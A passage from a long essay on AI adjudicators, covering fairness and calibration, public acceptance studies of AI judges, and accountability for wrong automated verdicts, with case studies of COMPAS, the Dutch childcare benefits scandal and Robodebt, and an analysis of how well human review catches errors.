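Calibration alone doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose the marketplace's system scores every message at either 80 or 20 per cent and condemns those at 80. It gives the high score to 500 of 1,000 messages in clumsy English and to 200 of 1,000 in fluent English. If the scores are calibrated for both groups, the system condemns 100 of the 500 innocent messages in clumsy English, or 20 per cent, but only 40 of the 680 in fluent English, or about 6 per cent. Huq is therefore right to include equality separately, but somebody still has to decide what equality requires here.

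Giving everyone an appeal to a human can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents appeal against low grades their children deserved, and fallible reviewers raise them. In an example with invented numbers, an AI gets 50 of 1,000 rulings wrong and 200 people appeal, 20 of them with good reason. If reviewers are right 85 per cent of the time, they correct 17 mistakes but overturn 27 sound rulings, so errors rise from 50 to 60. Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review algorithmic output badly.

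That is a reason to design appeals carefully rather than abolish them. If the reviewers overturned sound rulings only 5 per cent of the time, perhaps because they required clear evidence of a mistake, they would add 9 errors and the total would fall to 42. An appeal also gives a person the chance to have somebody look at her evidence, which calibration can't do. If her case is one of the 50 mistakes, she will want that chance, and she won't care much that the system is as accurate as its operator promised.

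Huq's argument is also narrower than it first appears. He wrote about machine learning that needs many similar past cases, and he excluded many of the matters that courts now resolve through trials. LLMs have made the need for similar cases less important. But Huq also says that machines shouldn't make ethical or "morally charged" judgments, and a finding of guilt usually involves such a judgment. He and Chakravarti may therefore disagree very little about murder trials.

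### Parking fines and criminal convictions

A parking fine raises few of these concerns. If a camera shows that a driver overstayed by 20 minutes, the fine doesn't condemn her as a person, and it matters little whether the one who imposed it could also get a ticket. Mercy matters occasionally, such as when she overstayed to help a passenger having a heart attack. An explicit exception for emergencies and a cheap appeal to a person would cover most such cases. Beyond that, drivers probably have more to gain from Huq's right than from a right to a human decision.

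All four arguments apply to a murder conviction, though not equally. The need for mercy is a weaker objection to an AI verdict than it seems, because a human judge could still choose the sentence and a president or governor could grant a pardon. Role-reversibility applies better to juries than to professional judges. The argument about condemnation is probably the strongest, because it would apply even if AI judges were more accurate than human ones and better at noticing what makes a case unusual.

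Many other rulings fall between these two. For these, it is more useful to ask whether the ruling blames someone and how much the people affected need to tell their story than to look at its legal category. Watching television without a licence is a crime in Britain, but convicting someone of it is much more like issuing a parking fine than convicting a murderer. The marketplace's finding that a buyer harassed a seller isn't criminal, but it blames the buyer and stays on his profile. The South African school case didn't require the judges to condemn anyone, but the parents and children had an obvious interest in being heard by a person.

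A judge can't sincerely condemn a man unless she believes he did it. This is a problem for a possible compromise for serious crimes, in which an AI finds the facts and a human judge pronounces the defendant guilty. If the judge relies on the AI's findings, she is condemning someone whose case she hasn't considered, which is close to what the Quebec arbitrator did. If she considers the evidence and reaches her own conclusion, she is the one deciding, and the AI is only her adviser.

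## Do people accept AI verdicts, and does their acceptance matter?

A legislature could lawfully give minor cases to an AI adjudicator and still find that people ignored its rulings. How much this would matter depends on who enforces them. If an online marketplace's software suspends every buyer whom the AI finds guilty of harassment, the suspension takes effect whether or not anyone respects the finding. But the marketplace can't make sellers turn the same buyer away on other sites. When ordinary people do the punishing, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model, a verdict has no effect if they ignore it. Even a state needs cooperation, because it can send bailiffs after some of the people who don't pay their fines, but not after all of them.

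In the 1980s, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the law and their dealings with police and courts, then interviewed about half of them again a year later. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair, not just on whether they had won. Tyler and others have since found that people look for a chance to speak, a neutral decision-maker and respectful treatment.

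*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews research on what makes people see a decision as fair. People want to speak partly because it might change the result, but many value speaking even when it probably won't, because being allowed to speak treats them as members of the community. This benefit depends on their feeling that somebody heard them. People also see a decision as fairer when it comes with reasons that seem sincere and adequate.

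Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and respect for the law may lead people both to obey it and to think well of judges. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in 2017 that researchers had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to comply. A low fairness rating for AI judges is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure how many people would disobey them.

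### The same decision from a human and from an AI

In September 2020, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gave 1,710 Americans, chosen to resemble the national population, one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he is sentenced for manslaughter after waving a gun at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack. He loses in all three, and the manslaughter sentence is the maximum.

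The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.30 points, and a decision that people could follow added 0.31.

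In March 2021, the researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The gap was 0.58 points, while a hearing added 0.29 and a decision people could follow added 0.30. Their regression gives these average ratings:

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

The gap is real but modest. If we picked one participant who read about the human judge and one who read about the algorithm at random, the first would give the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. In the first experiment, ratings depended more on the story than on whether a human or an algorithm decided the case. Participants gave the algorithm that imposed the maximum sentence about 4.4, but gave the human arbitrator who refused the camera refund only 3.6.

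The researchers suggest that a better procedure could offset the gap in perceived fairness. In the bail experiment, a hearing and an understandable decision together raised perceived fairness about as much as replacing the human judge lowered it. But these improvements helped human judges at least as much, so an AI that offers both only matches a human who offers neither. That comparison can still be realistic. For example, an AI that let people explain why they had no television licence might seem as fair as a magistrate who convicts them from the documents in a few minutes.

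The decisions that participants could follow came from a flowchart, which anyone could use to see how different facts would change the result. An LLM doesn't decide this way, and the reasons it writes may leave out what determined its answer. Participants therefore favored a feature that an LLM judge can't truthfully be said to have.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also estimated why people rated the algorithm lower. They attributed 29 per cent of the gap to doubts about its accuracy, 27 per cent to doubts about its thoroughness, 12 per cent to a belief that it understood John's perspective less well, and only 2 per cent to a belief that he had less chance to speak. These figures assume, roughly, that nothing unmeasured affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which is a strong assumption that nobody can verify. If the figures are right, a published record of accurate rulings might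 do more to increase acceptance than a more sympathetic manner.

A feature in The Nation (2026) argues that robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The experiments are some evidence against this, since participants thought that a hearing before an algorithm made the process fairer, but none of them had to argue their own case to an algorithm to avoid jail.

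### How much human involvement satisfies people?

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, comparing sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, having a human make the final decision eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions, even when the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, similarly found that people rated joint decisions much like human ones and AI decisions as less fair.

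Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight leads people to accept a flawed algorithm. Nevada's plan for five-minute rulings on unemployment benefits shows why this is a serious concern. If claimants are as satisfied with five minutes of review as with an hour, the department can't rely on complaints about fairness to find out whether five minutes is too short.

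Other researchers did find that people react negatively when judges use AI. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (2025), Americans rated judges who relied on their own expertise as fairer and more legitimate than judges who used AI. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports that the more judges and legislators used AI, the less moral authority people gave the resulting law. Differences in how the studies described judges' use of AI may explain some of the conflicting results. Saying that the judge keeps the final say makes the AI sound like an assistant, while contrasting AI with expertise may suggest that the judge has given something up.

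Giving reasons can also make automated decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 Germans about decisions on a refugee's request to move to another city, a child's daycare place and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants saw only the outcome. Others also read that it followed the "applicable regulations", saw the general criteria, or learned how the criteria applied to the person or what would have changed the result. Explanations specific to the person raised fairness ratings more than formal ones did. They raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, which largely closed the gap between the two.

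Empty reasons satisfied people in this experiment less than a brief human review satisfied people in the other experiments. But nobody in this experiment was accused of wrongdoing. A clear explanation may be enough for a mother who learns that the daycare centre is full but not for a buyer whom the marketplace calls a harasser.

### Which cases, and which people?

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. One of these, by Kim and Peng (2024), found a general aversion to AI judges that varied with the kind of case and with participants' race. In the John Smith experiments, by contrast, the gap was not significantly larger in the manslaughter case than in the camera case.

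Emotion may matter more than how much is at stake. In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, 608 Americans imagined getting divorced. Some had a simple case, and others had one complicated by property and inheritance or by strong feelings. Overall, they trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones, and they trusted algorithmic judges especially little in the emotional cases.

People can even prefer an AI to a human when the job is to apply a settled rule. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found across five studies that consumers rated AI more highly than humans at upholding existing moral rules, largely because they didn't suspect it of ulterior motives. An example is checking a clothing company's suppliers for forced labour, where the rule is clear and a human inspector might have a reason to ignore violations. People might therefore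 accept a marketplace AI's ruling on "I will burn your shop down" but object when it rules on a borderline case like the Saturday message.

Surveys seem to disagree about whether people want AI in court, partly because their questions differ. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites German and Dutch research in which people saw legal uses of AI as especially risky and gave them little support. Someone could hold both views by thinking that AI judges are dangerous but human judges are worse.

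Kieslich and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 488 Germans about using generative AI for legal advice and for settling disputes. To settle a dispute, the AI would read both sides' documents and propose a solution in place of a human judge. The respondents identified a wide range of risks and benefits and weighed them against one another, so their views of legal AI were at least partly reasoned. But the proposed solution could be binding or advisory, and people may feel very differently about the two.

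The differences between racial groups matter especially because an average can hide them. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the human-review research, reported more than 4,800 observations and a smaller fairness gap among Black than White participants. In the later results, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. One possible explanation is that people who expect less from human judges mind less when an AI replaces one, and are less reassured when a human signs the ruling.

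*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools* also found that Black participants rated judges' legitimacy higher than White and Hispanic participants did, and took this to suggest that Black participants were more open to AI. That follows only if they gave higher ratings particularly to judges who used AI, rather than to all the judges.

Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, ran three studies with 804 participants in which an AI found statistical signs of possible human prejudice in politically charged settings. Participants' views of the findings also depended partly on whether the findings fitted their politics. This is a problem for any adjudicator, human or AI, because a ruling has no authority if people follow it only when they already agree with it.

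### People who have received an AI ruling

Nearly all this evidence comes from people imagining an AI judge, often one judging somebody else. That is useful in one respect, because sellers help enforce the marketplace's verdicts, and a seller who learns that it has found a stranger guilty of harassment is in much the same position as the people who read about John. But the participants only had to choose a number from 1 to 7, while a seller who turns a buyer away loses a sale.

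*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) put paid participants in a live dispute. Each played a seller arguing with a buyer, always played by an AI model, over a refund, bad reviews and an apology. Some pairs had an LLM mediator, some had another paid participant as mediator, and others had none. If the two sides reached no deal, they and any mediator lost their bonus. This is much closer to real experience than reading a story about a hypothetical person, but a mediator can't impose a result. The human mediators were also ordinary crowdworkers, so beating them would be weak evidence of how an AI compares with a professional.

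There seems to be almost no published research on how people behave after an AI has issued a binding ruling against them. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, so it can't have provided much evidence. Automated moderators have ruled against millions of people, but it's hard to tell whether users who don't complain accept the ruling. They may agree with it, may not have noticed it, or may think that complaining is pointless. Low appeal rates, like those reported from China's internet courts, are ambiguous for the same reason.

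The closest large-scale evidence may come from eBay, whose software handled tens of millions of disputes a year, mostly without staff. Colin Rule, who had run the system, reported in 2012 that buyers tended to use the site more after a dispute, even if they lost, unless the process took weeks. This suggests that people will put up with losing to software if the process is quick. But many of those disputes ended in negotiation rather than a ruling, and buyers who kept using the site may still have resented the decision.

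*Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey by the American Arbitration Association and the legal research company Jus Mundi, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Both organisations sell AI products to these professionals, so they benefit from this conclusion. The comparison doesn't show that experience increases trust, because lawyers who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it. Using AI to research a case is also different from having it decide against you.

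A marketplace could find out much more by sending reports at random to the AI or to a human moderator, telling the parties which one had decided, and recording how many losing buyers appealed, apologised or came back under another name. It could also count how many other sellers respected each finding. The marketplace should warn people about the trial and let them appeal to a person, although the appeals would make the results slightly harder to interpret.

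### Does acceptance show that an AI may decide?

If people in the trial respect the AI's rulings as much as the moderators', that would show that the AI can keep order, but not whether the marketplace is entitled to use it. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that the public can be wrong about who deserves power. Volkswagen, for example, was widely admired before its cheating on emissions tests became known.

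Stone and Mittelstadt think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems. Once an institution becomes part of daily life, people are reluctant to reconsider whether it should have its power, and they tend to overlook its misconduct. Stone and Mittelstadt call this "embeddedness". Automated decisions also seem objective, an impression that large amounts of data can strengthen, and vendors often keep the details secret. A seller could easily come to accept the system without good reason if she earns her living on the marketplace, sees a neat finding on every suspended buyer's profile and can't inspect the system.

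Consumers in the compliance studies liked AI because it had no ulterior motives, but the company that chooses and adjusts the AI may have plenty. If the marketplace makes most of its money from a few big buyers, it has an interest in a system that goes easy on them, and a seller who believes the AI is impartial won't think to ask about that interest. Similarly, the minimal human review that satisfied some participants gave them little protection.

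But people who have used a system for years may have learned that it usually gets things right. Publishing its errors could help show whether they accept its verdicts for that reason or out of habit or indifference. Suppose the marketplace announced that its AI wrongly condemned buyers with clumsy English three times as often as others. If acceptance stayed the same, it would look like habit or indifference. If it fell sharply, people had probably accepted the verdicts because they believed the system was fair, and they would be right to reconsider.

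Stone and Mittelstadt give acceptance some weight because institutions need public support to keep operating. People can therefore force institutions to change by withdrawing that support, as campaigners did with Nike and Apple over sweatshop labour. Henning and Langenbach add that using procedures most people consider fair has some value in itself, apart from its effect on compliance.

This suggests that acceptance can't make an AI adjudicator legitimate, but persistent rejection can still be a reason not to impose one. Being judged by a process you find degrading is a harm, even if the process is accurate. When most of a community has thought about AI judges and doesn't want them, a government that imposes them anyway treats its citizens' judgment about their own institutions as an obstacle. Kieslich and colleagues argue that AI-assisted justice lacks democratic legitimacy if citizens have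 no say in which uses of AI are acceptable.

A critic could answer that the public has rejected good judges before. Many people once objected to women judges, and their objections were no reason to keep women off the bench. But excluding women wronged them, while rejecting an AI system presumably doesn't wrong the system. It might wrong people like the tenant with the $600 deposit, who would get no ruling without an AI one. Their claim is strong, and a majority that can afford lawyers shouldn't be able to defeat it merely because they dislike AI judges.

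Objections based on a mistake also deserve less weight than objections that survive correction. If people oppose an AI tribunal only because they overestimate how many errors it makes, the government should show them its record before deciding whether to go ahead. The fairness gap appeared in experiments from 2020 and again in research published in 2026, so several years of chatbot use don't seem to have removed it. But hardly anyone has seen a reliable record of what an AI judge does.

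It also matters who objects. If 900 of a town's residents would rate an AI court at 5 out of 7 and the other 100 at 2, the average is still 4.7, but those 100 may live in the neighbourhood where half the court's defendants live. A comfortable majority that dislikes AI can also keep a minority in front of human judges it has good reason to distrust. A town could learn more by offering both kinds of hearing at the same price and recording who chose which. If most defendants from that neighbourhood waited months for a human judge when they could have had an AI ruling the same day, the town would need a very good reason to close the human court.

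## Who answers for a wrong AI verdict?

Suppose the town does close its human court, and the AI court then fines a man for speeding in a car he sold last year. He needs someone to explain the ruling, someone with the power to reverse it, and someone to repair the harm, which may include a lost driving job as well as the fine. If carelessness or dishonesty caused the mistake, whoever was responsible should face consequences. Accountability covers all four, and they can fall to different people or to nobody.

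### How human judges answer for their mistakes

A human judge explains her own ruling, and a higher court can reverse it. Elletson (2026) reported in *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* that a Georgia appeals court had overturned an order containing mistakes and at least one invented case.

Remedies for the harm are less consistent. A successful appeal usually recovers money that changed hands, but not a job or home that the appellant gave up in the meantime. Many governments compensate people who went to prison for crimes they didn't commit, but few other victims of judicial error get anything from the state.

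Judges almost never pay damages for wrong rulings, and in the United States people can't sue them for damages even over malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter. The girl had no hearing and no lawyer, and believed she was having her appendix out. The usual justification is that every case has a loser, and if losers could sue, judges might start to favour the party most likely to do so. Prosecutors can still charge judges with crimes. Two Pennsylvania judges went to prison over money they took from people behind private juvenile detention centres.

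In August 2026, a federal court applied this immunity to a judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI. The plaintiff in *Phillips v. Parlade* was a lawyer who, FindLaw reports, represented himself in a suit over motions he had filed in a Nevada family court. He alleged that the judge had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence", and argued that a ruling without human thought wasn't a judicial act. According to *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026), the court considered whether issuing the ruling was a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before her, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with her in her official capacity. The court found that issuing the ruling was a judicial act and dismissed the suit for good.

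Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that she used AI. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court also didn't decide whether a judge may use AI this way. Since the court left that question open, and a ruling can be thrown out without making its author liable, the decision is compatible with the one in Quebec, where a court annulled an award because the arbitrator had probably delegated it to AI.

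The court's answer is probably right for lawsuits, though it is odd to protect a judge's independence when the complaint is that she never used it. If alleging AI use were enough to get around immunity, any losing party could allege it and demand to know how the judge wrote her opinion. But the answer is right only if some other process can deal with a judge who really does delegate her decisions.

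A judge would have to answer for a wrong AI verdict through discipline or damage to her reputation. Browning (2025) finds that several provisions of the Model Code of Judicial Conduct apply to judges' use of generative AI, and The Washington Times (2025) quotes a suggestion that judicial conduct commissions could impose consequences. In 2025, two federal judges admitted that staff using AI had produced flawed opinions. But the federal courts' administrative office doesn't systematically track such incidents, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), so it can't tell how common they are.

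Publicity can also hurt a judge who uses AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that an appeals court remarked in an opinion that the trial judge had told a newspaper about using AI in an election case, though the court wasn't sure he had meant the case under appeal. The Louisiana judge Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, argues that judges must take full responsibility for every word they write. Most judges care what their colleagues think of them, which probably does more to enforce that duty than the small risk of discipline.

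### Who could answer for an AI adjudicator?

An AI adjudicator has no salary, career or reputation to lose. Its operator can retrain it or shut it down, which may prevent further mistakes but doesn't make anyone answer for a wrong verdict it has already given. The only parties left to answer for that verdict are the body that uses the system, the company that supplies it and whoever reviews its rulings.

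The body that uses an AI system is the obvious choice to answer for its wrong verdicts, because that body picked the system, can reverse its rulings and keeps the money the system saves. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after the airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

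Courts and arbitration bodies may be harder to hold liable. American courts generally extend an arbitrator's immunity to the organisation that runs the arbitration, and an organisation that replaced its arbitrators with software could ask for the same protection. Its case would be weaker, because fear of a lawsuit might push a human arbitrator towards the richer party but would give an organisation a good reason to test its software. Removing immunity still has some risk, since the organisation might adjust the software to favour parties who sue.

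The supplier knows the model best, but it can blame the customer's badly written rules while the customer blames the model. Courts have settled little of this. *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a New York case brought by a lawyer who had filed a brief with AI-generated errors. The judge held that the court officials who had referred her for discipline were immune, and declined to take up her product liability claims against OpenAI. A new European Union directive makes suppliers liable for defective software they put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers harms such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so a tenant who wrongly lost her $600 deposit couldn't use it.

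Suppliers can also withhold the explanation. Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, Northpointe's risk score, rated him a high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis couldn't find out how the score weighted his answers because Northpointe treated that as a trade secret.

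The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind his COMPAS risk score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also told judges not to use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required a written warning about the tool's secrecy and limitations. But checking the inputs isn't enough, because COMPAS could produce a misleading score from correct answers if, for example, it gave far too much weight to a defendant's age. The warning doesn't give judges a way to find such a mistake.

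The human reviewer is the easiest person to blame for a wrong AI verdict. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person takes the blame for a system they barely control. A Nevada referee with five minutes to approve a ruling on unemployment benefits would fit the description.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

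The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved machine learning. The government paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 per cent for those on low incomes. In 2013, the tax authority began using a model that scored each application's risk of being inaccurate and adjusted itself as it learned from new cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model took into account whether applicants were Dutch citizens and gave non-citizens higher risk scores.

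A high score stopped the payments and sent the file to a civil servant. According to Amnesty International, she had to review it by hand without knowing why the model had flagged it. She could still look for mistakes in the paperwork, and a missing signature was enough for the authority to demand back everything the family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let them pay in instalments. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud investigations, which gave it an incentive to find fraud.

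One student with three small children got a bill for more than €100,000, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, and the ordeal lasted nine years. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Judges could have reversed the demands, but the highest court for such cases upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that the first parliamentary inquiry had concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges played a part in the scandal. The cabinet resigned a month later. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that all three branches of government had failed to protect people, and that officials had made the harm worse by sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores". It warned that the causes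 of the scandal remained.

The model was only one of those causes, and Amnesty International calls it a small but important part of the scandal. It unfairly exposed non-citizens to investigation, but officials and courts were responsible for the ruinous repayments that followed. If the model had not used nationality, the same rules would still have bankrupted parents over missing signatures, although the mix of parents would have been different.

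Repairing the harm has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2025, it had cost about €6.9 billion, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. A copy of the answers at berthub.eu puts the expected total at no more than €11.6 billion. Officials had also assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation by that date. Each recognised victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400, according to a ministerial letter in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) shows that the work was unfinished in July 2026, when parliament was asking whether some people had received too much.

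Individual officials faced few consequences. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021, but the tax authority paid with taxpayers' money, some of which came from the victims.

### Robodebt

Despite its name, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula rather than machine learning. The royal commission that investigated it called it "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its instructions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

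Australian welfare payments depend on what someone earns in each fortnight. Robodebt took the income that an employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole year, and spread it evenly:

ȳ = Y / n

The formula divides the reported income, Y, by n, the number of fortnights in the period. Suppose a student earns $15,000 over ten fortnights, then has no work for sixteen and correctly claims benefits. The formula gives her an income of about $577 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that she was overpaid about $213 in each of the sixteen fortnights. She receives a bill for roughly $3,400, though she owes nothing.

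Officials had compared tax and welfare records for years, but they used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's account of what changed. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week. It planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years. Recipients had to disprove the figures themselves, and some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

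By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 of them, had debts based on averaging. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty, which by law required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income, but nobody seems to have considered whether they had. Robodebt was therefore deciding that people had done wrong, a decision the Dutch model officially left to civil servants.

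The debt notices didn't explain how the system had calculated the debts. People could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. Government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that it was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

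The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Ministers had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Victims who joined a class action received about A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each.

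The royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and referred six people for further investigation. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and one by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It didn't refer either for prosecution because it didn't have enough admissible evidence. A separate inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct but named only two, both former department heads, SBS reported.

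The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Nearly three years later, in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions.

Neither scandal is good evidence of how often an LLM would make mistakes. An LLM given the student's payslips would probably detect that she had been out of work for sixteen fortnights. But a more capable system wouldn't have made the department obey the tribunal, and it might have made officials even less willing to believe the people who complained.

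### Does a human in the loop help?

The usual remedy for machine error is to keep a human in the loop, who must review or sign each ruling before it takes effect. In *Scaling Justice*, Markovich (2026) warns of a "myth of verification", the assumption that human oversight is enough by itself. Reviewers are short of time, may not understand the technology and tend to trust its output.

Experiments support this warning. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For about half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others scored 85 per cent.

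A 2023 study measured more directly how often people resist bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

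In 2024, Spanish psychologists asked volunteers to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own view. In a study of 181 recruiters assessing job applications, the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that those with a better AI paid less attention and were less accurate than those with a worse one.

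A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. But when the human was better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone. Human review may therefore be most useful while AI adjudicators are still worse than human judges. None of these experiments tested judges reviewing an LLM's rulings, so nobody can say with confidence how many errors judges would catch.

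Suppose an AI adjudicator issues 10,000 rulings, 2 per cent of which are wrong, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors. They correct 60 of the 200 wrong rulings, so 140 stand. They will probably also spoil some correct rulings. The number of wrong rulings after review is

N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

where N is the number of rulings, e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of correct rulings that they spoil. If f is just 1 per cent, they add 98 errors to the 140, making 238. That is worse than having no review. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if reviewers spoil fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 correct rulings.

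Reviewers would do better if they decided each case before seeing the AI's ruling, but then the court would save little by using AI. It would take less work to slip in rulings with known mistakes and see how many the reviewers catch. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Such tests would at least stop an operator from claiming that a signature proves somebody checked.

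### Appeals, audits, logs and liability

Appeals to a human direct attention to cases where someone thinks the ruling is wrong and can usually point to the mistake. But many people never appeal. If a quarter of the 140 people appeal and reviewers correct 80 per cent of their cases, 28 rulings change and 112 still stand. In the 2015 trials of Robodebt, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department.

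The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that anyone affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review and a plain-language explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. This protects people who would otherwise pay because they can't afford to wait. The commission also wanted the tribunal's important first-level decisions published. If one appeal reveals a faulty rule, the operator should correct every ruling that relied on it, including rulings on people who never appealed.

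Random audits can find mistakes that nobody complains about. Checking 200 of the 10,000 rulings would turn up about three of the 140 errors on average, assuming the auditors are always right. About one audit in 17 would find none, so a single clean audit proves little. Twelve monthly audits of that size would find about 34 errors if the error rate stayed the same, enough to estimate the rate roughly and perhaps to notice if one group suffered most of the errors. The royal commission proposed a public body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and its audits would be more credible than an operator's audits of itself.

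Published logs would also let journalists and researchers look for patterns. The logs should record which version of the system made each ruling and whether a person changed it. But a log of harassment cases could expose the sellers who complained, and removing names may not be enough if the messages describe a particular shop. Giving approved researchers access to the full records would be safer than publishing everything.

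None of these remedies pays the victims. Under strict liability, the deployer would compensate anyone harmed by a wrong ruling, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. If each of the 140 errors cost someone $600, the deployer would owe $84,000, or $8.40 per ruling. An accurate system would cost less to run than an error-prone one, and victims wouldn't have to work out whether the supplier or the deployer was at fault. The deployer could recover the money from the supplier if their contract allowed it.

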